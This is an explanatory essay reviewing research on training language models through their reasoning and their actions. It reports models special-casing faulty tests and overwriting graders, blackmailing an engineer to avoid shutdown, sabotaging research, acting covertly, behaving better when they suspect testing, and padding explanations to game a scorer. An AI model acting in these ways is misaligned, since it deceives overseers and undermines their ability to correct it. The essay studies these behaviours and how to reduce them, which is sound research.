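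The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini small programming problems, each with a few tests, one of which was wrong. In one problem, the program had to return the smallest of three numbers, and the faulty test gave 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0. A correct program fails that test, so the only way to pass them all was to write an exception for the faulty case, which the researchers counted as cheating.

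To produce the examples, the researchers told the model to pass the tests even if it had to write exceptions. It cheated 28 percent of the time. They drew ten answers to each problem, kept only honest ones and checked these by hand, which left 146 examples. Then they deleted the instruction to cheat and fine-tuned the model on the examples, as though it had written them in response to an ordinary request.

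After training, the model cheated significantly more often on new problems of the same type. When the researchers trained it on its honest answers and left the instruction to cheat in place, it cheated less.

The reasoning is the likely cause. In half of the examples the model mentioned the tests, in 32 percent it said it intended to pass them, and in 20 percent it pointed out that one was wrong. In the problem about the smallest number, the model considered working around the faulty test, decided to "implement the correct logic first", and wrote a correct program. Training on that example makes the model more likely to write the correct program, but also more likely to think about how to get past a test.

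Invented figures show how the second effect can win. Suppose that training halves the rate of cheating after any given kind of reasoning.

| | Reasons about getting past the tests | Cheats after such reasoning | Cheats after other reasoning | Cheats overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that rarely cheats, before training | 10% | 60% | 2% | 7.8% |
| Same model, after training | 40% | 30% | 1% | 12.6% |
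| Model that often cheats, before training | 80% | 60% | 2% | 48.4% |
| Same model, after training | 80% | 30% | 1% | 24.2% |

The model that rarely cheated now cheats more because it reasons about the tests four times as often, even though it has become more honest after each kind of reasoning. The model in the lower rows already reasoned about the tests most of the time, so it only gains from the more honest answers.

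Real models showed the same pattern. When Azarbal and colleagues trained other models on GPT-4o-mini's examples, GPT-4o cheated more, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated often before this training, cheated less. Readers of the post proposed much the same explanation. All of these models still cheated more than when they were trained with the original instruction left in.

A model can sometimes pick up a trait from another model's output even when the text shows no sign of it, but this mostly happens when both began as the same model. The test on other models found that the effect carried over to them too, so this hidden transfer cannot be the whole explanation.

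The experiment did not include a model trained on the same honest programs with the reasoning removed. That test would show whether the extra cheating came from the reasoning or from something in the programs themselves. Azarbal and colleagues agreed with readers that it would be valuable. They found the effect in only one kind of task, including a multiple-choice version of it.

Turner concluded more broadly that reward strengthens whatever processes led up to the rewarded act, including some that did not help produce the reward. This resembles an idea from behavior analysis. In Paniagua and Baer's chain, a reward at the end also supports the earlier links. Here the early link was thinking about the tests. In the training examples it was followed by an honest program, but in the new problems it sometimes led to cheating.

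The same change of prompts can also reduce misbehavior. In a follow-up, *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, the model writes its answers under a prompt that discourages misbehavior, then learns from them as though the prompt had permitted it. This kept models from learning to write special cases for faulty tests, overwrite the code that graded them, or flatter users. The models wrote both their reasoning and their answers under the stricter prompt, so the result doesn't show whether the reasoning or the answers reduced the misbehavior.

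### Paying only for the presses

The training examples in these programming experiments contained both words and deeds. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* rewarded the model's deeds without directly rewarding its reasoning. Its setup closely resembles the button experiments. The prompt tells the model that it is in a room with several colored buttons, each with its own average payoff, and that it has 50 presses to earn as much as it can.

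The models, three sizes of Google's Gemma 2, explored too little. When they reasoned in writing, the two larger ones tried about 65 percent of the ten buttons and the smallest tried 40 percent. They then mostly kept to whichever button had given the highest reward. Without written reasoning, all three tried only about a quarter of the buttons.

The researchers then asked the largest model to follow a standard rule, which adds a bonus to a button's average payoff when the model has pressed it only a few times. The model usually worked out correctly which button the rule favored. Even so, it chose the best of the buttons it had already tried 58 percent of the time, and the button the rule favored only 21 percent of the time.

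During reinforcement learning, the two smaller models received the reward from whichever button they chose, with a penalty if they failed to name a valid one. Their reasoning was not graded. After training, both models lost less reward by choosing inferior buttons, and the smallest model tried more of the buttons. Adding an extra point for pressing any untried button further raised the share of buttons the smallest model tried, from about 50 to 70 percent.

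The reasoning helped even though nobody rewarded it. When the smallest model trained without writing any reasoning, it ended up barely as good as it had been with reasoning before training. But models that learned by imitating an expert program did about as well as the program, whether or not the examples included written calculations. This suggests that the words helped the model find better actions during training, and that a model with good actions to copy did not need them.

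The paper concludes that reinforcement learning narrowed the gap between knowing what to do and doing it. The evidence is indirect, because the researchers measured the gap in the largest model but trained the two smaller ones. A model that explores more and earns more may have begun to follow its own calculations, or it may have learned better button-pressing habits that have little to do with those calculations.

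### Training a model to reason from a policy

Developers have also trained models to reason explicitly from written principles. In December 2024, OpenAI described a method called *deliberative alignment*. It gave a model a safety policy and collected the model's answers to users' requests, along with its reasoning about how the policy applied. It then removed the policy from the prompts and fine-tuned a model on the reasoning and answers, so that it would learn to recall the policy without seeing it. During later reinforcement learning, another model scored the answers using the policy but did not see the reasoning.

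The trained models were better at resisting attempts to trick them into harmful answers and refused fewer harmless requests. Azarbal and colleagues later removed an instruction in the same way, but their instruction had told the model to cheat.

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems for deception, tried the method against covert misbehavior, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding relevant information. They trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason from principles that forbid such acts. In tests that differed from its training, its rate of covert actions fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent.

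Part of the drop may have occurred because the trained models thought they were being tested. Their reasoning often included remarks to that effect, and the researchers showed that models behaved better when they thought so. In studies of people, experimenters call this a demand characteristic, and a skeptic can raise the same objection about the students in 1982. Training also covered both reasoning and conduct, so it is unclear from this result whether the new reasoning produced the new conduct.

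### Good conduct with and without reasons

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) came closer to separating the two. It studied fictional dilemmas in which a model working on its own could pursue its goal by blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so 22 percent of the time.

The researchers first fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which it had behaved well. They then made other sets of examples by adding instructions to the prompt, such as being open about uncertainty and working within established rules. With these instructions, the model was more likely to discuss the ethics of its situation. The researchers removed the instructions before training and again kept only the examples of good behavior.

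| Training examples | Rate of misbehavior afterwards |
|---|---|
| None of these | 22% |
| The model behaves well in similar dilemmas | 15% |
| The model behaves well and gives ethical reasons | About 3% |
| The same, with nearly three times as much text | About 1% |
| The model advises a user who faces a dilemma | About as low, with one twenty-eighth as much text |

The most useful comparison is between the second and third rows. In both sets, the model turned down the unethical option in every example, so the difference must come from something else in the responses. The amount of training data does not explain it, because the researchers got similar results when they repeated some of the measurements with 8,000 examples in every set.

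The reasons given are the most obvious explanation for the difference, but the actions also differed. In one example written under the added instructions, the model planned to document the problem, object openly to an unfair rule and raise it through proper channels. In one written without them, it mostly reviewed its task and circumstances. The model refused to cheat in both, but the first example also showed what to do instead. A comparison that kept the actions the same and changed only the explanation would be more convincing.

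Kutasov and colleagues use "reasoning" to mean the explanation the model gives in its response. They had switched off the separate reasoning text that Claude can write before responding. The experiment therefore tests explanations that people can read in the answer, whereas deliberative alignment trained the text that comes before the answer.

### Advice to someone else

The advice examples in the last row of the table come closest in this research to training words alone, because the model takes no action in them. A user describes a dilemma in which breaking a norm or getting around oversight would help achieve a reasonable goal, and the model suggests what to do. Training the model to advise users well also changed its own choices in a test where it faced a dilemma itself and could act on it with software tools.

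The model's behavior depended heavily on what it was trained to advise and how it explained that advice, not just on its being trained to give advice. As the last step in preparing the examples, Claude rewrote each response to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without this step, the model still misbehaved 19 percent of the time after training, little better than the original 22 percent. Leaving out an earlier step, in which Claude improved the users' questions, raised the rate only to 2 percent.

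Words carried over to deeds here but not when Xu and colleagues reversed models' opinions. The models differ greatly in size and ability, which alone could explain the different results, but the training also differed. Xu and colleagues trained models to say the opposite of what they had said before. Claude Sonnet 4 already behaved well in 78 percent of the dilemmas, so the advice pushed it further in a direction it mostly took anyway. This resembles the experiments with people, in which preschoolers were unlikely to follow through on a promise about a toy they disliked.

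Unlike a single letter, the advice also contained reasons that could apply to a new case. And the model could write out its reasoning when it faced its own dilemma. In one example from before the training, it argued that its assigned goal justified using an engineer's affair against him. In one from afterward, it went through five options and accepted the decision to shut it down. It may have applied the kind of reasoning it had practiced for users to itself, much as a person who repeats "to the right" then moves to the right.

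Those examples don't show that the reasoning controlled the action. To test that, the researchers could put the old argument for blackmail into the trained model's reasoning and see whether the model resorts to blackmail again. If it still refuses, the training probably changed the model's behavior through the shared weights, and the better reasoning merely accompanies that change.

### Reading about good conduct

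Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and fictional stories in which AI characters behave well. The stories were not specifically about blackmail, and they described the characters' reasoning as well as their actions. Training on a large set of these documents and stories reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent.

This training resembles reading more than speaking, since the text isn't the model's side of a conversation. When the researchers rewrote the documents as questions and answers, models learned the facts in the constitution less well. The researchers suggest that a model trained to answer questions about its values might learn that its answers are true, or might only learn to make up answers of that sort. This recalls the difference between a tact and a mand, since an answer can become more frequent without coming under the control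 of what it describes.

The better models also blackmailed less, and their answers to open-ended questions about values were more in line with the constitution. But their answers differed somewhat depending on whether they were asked what Claude believes or what they themselves believe, and this was still true of the later Claude Opus 4.5. A model can apparently learn to describe a character without fully applying that description to itself.

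Developers usually carry out reinforcement learning after other training, and it could have erased what the model had learned from the documents. To check whether the improvement would survive, the researchers took versions of a smaller model that had and had not trained on the documents, and put both through reinforcement learning aimed at preventing harmful behavior. The versions that had trained on the documents still did better afterward.

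### Does the improvement spread?

Training on near copies of the test was less reliable. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained this way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations very different from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. In the experiments with Claude Sonnet 4, the version trained on advice did best on a broader assessment of misbehavior, even though its training examples looked least like the original dilemmas.

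Seven months later, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, was more pessimistic and said that alignment training often generalizes poorly. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that researchers increasingly need to look inside models to predict how training will affect their alignment.

The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues found that one carefully edited set of advice generalized well, mainly in two older models and a limited number of tests, but that many other sets did not, including most of their first attempts. They had no systematic evidence on how the methods work as models grow. The interpretability team made its judgment after the release of much stronger models, some of which had broken into real computer systems or tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

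Lindsey also described a change that could weaken any method based on written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra reveals less than that of an earlier model. If the model makes more of its decision before or outside the text, improving the text will change less of what it does. The advice might still work if it changes the weights in a way that also affects those unwritten decisions.

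Teaching a model better reasons is different from penalizing it for stating bad intentions, because the penalty can stop the model from stating them without changing its behavior.

### Rewarding an explanation on its own

The models in the experiments on advice and on opinions learned from examples, whereas the students in 1982 produced their own sentences and earned points for the better ones. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) is closer to the 1982 method, since it uses reinforcement learning to reward a model for its explanation of a decision.

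The researchers used problems in which a program could identify which features of a case determine the decision, and so could score an explanation exactly. After preliminary fine-tuning, the model's explanations scored 0.731 on problems it had not trained on. After 150 steps of training with the exact score as the reward, they scored 0.838 in one run and 0.905 in another. Rewarding only the outcome gave the model nothing to learn from in 137 of the 150 steps, and its explanation score fell to 0.714.

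A less exact reward produced worse explanations that still scored well. One version checked only whether the features cited in an explanation were enough to determine the decision, so the model learned to cite more and more of them. In one case it named eight features when three determined the decision, and the longer list was bound to pass the check because it included far more than was needed. The text of the explanations did not become noticeably longer, so a check on length would have missed the problem.

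A person who awarded points for guesses in 1982 could have noticed such padding and stopped awarding points for it, but an automatic scorer keeps rewarding it until someone changes the scorer. The choice of scorer therefore matters more for a model than it did for a student, particularly because the model may produce many thousands of explanations in training.

These results measure the quality of the explanations and don't show whether a model that learns to explain decisions correctly also makes better ones. To test that, the researchers would have to reward only the explanation and score the decision separately, ideally on problems where a wrong decision earns more reward. This would be similar to awarding points for "press slowly" when the button rewards fast pressing.

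### Confessing after the deed

In December 2025, OpenAI researchers trained a version of GPT-5 to follow an answer with a *confession*, a separate account of whether the model had complied with its instructions and where it had fallen short. They rewarded the confession only for honesty, and the confession did not affect the reward for the answer.

When a confession is rewarded separately from the answer, the model loses no reward by confessing. Suppose a model earns one point for an answer that games a test and another for an honest confession. It gets both points by gaming the test and admitting it. If it lost the answer's point by admitting it, the model would do better to hide what it had done whenever the scorer was unlikely to find out.

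The model often confessed when it had misbehaved in tests designed to provoke misbehavior, and training made its confessions modestly more honest. This training resembles Ribeiro's reward for accurate answers, except that the children were reporting on harmless play. A model can also make its report match its behavior without changing the behavior, a limitation Risley and Hart met with one of their groups in 1968.

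OpenAI intended the confessions to expose misbehavior, so this is not a failure. A developer who reads an honest confession can correct the model or fix the faulty test. But the developer has to keep the confession from affecting the reward for the answer, or the model will again have a reason to hide its misbehavior.

### Word, deed or both

Sorting the experiments by what the researchers trained helps explain some of their disagreements.

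| What training covered | Experiment | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Words: bare opinions | Xu and colleagues | Choices changed little, and often the wrong way |
| Words: reasoned advice to users | Kutasov and colleagues | The model's own misbehavior fell from 22 to about 1 percent |
| Words: explanations of decisions | *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* | Explanations improved under an exact score |
| Words: confessions after the deed | OpenAI, 2025 | Reports became modestly more honest |
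| Deeds: choices in described situations | Xu and colleagues | Stated opinions changed little, and often the wrong way |
| Deeds: button presses | *LLMs are Greedy Agents* | The models explored more and chose better |
| Both: reasoning about cheating, honest programs | Azarbal and colleagues | Cheating rose in models that had seldom cheated |
| Both: ethical reasons, good conduct | Kutasov and colleagues | Misbehavior fell to about 3 percent, against 15 without the reasons |
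| Both: reasoning from principles, good conduct | OpenAI and Apollo Research, 2025 | Covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 percent |

Training a model's words had very different results in the first two rows, so it matters a great deal which words a developer trains. In the two experiments that varied the reasoning but kept the final conduct acceptable, reasoning about how to cheat made cheating more common in some models, and ethical reasons made good conduct more common. In both, the words came in the same response as the deed and bore directly on it.

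In the rows marked "both", the developers chose one kind of conduct and trained the model to reason and act accordingly. This is not correspondence training in the sense used with children. A child who earned a snack for keeping a promise could often choose what to promise, at least in later versions such as Luciano and colleagues' task with three figures. Under an equivalent reward, a model would earn as much for planning to cheat and then cheating as for planning to be honest and then being honest. That would be a poor way to make a model behave well, but it could make the model's plans a better guide to its actions and make any later training on those plans more effective.

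Of these experiments, the ones on confessions come closest to rewarding a match between words and deeds, though the words describe what the model has already done. Israel found in 1973 that children who had practiced truthful reporting did not automatically keep their promises. The same two-step test, asking for a plan before the task and a confession after it, could show whether a model trained to confess honestly also becomes more likely to do what it says it will do.
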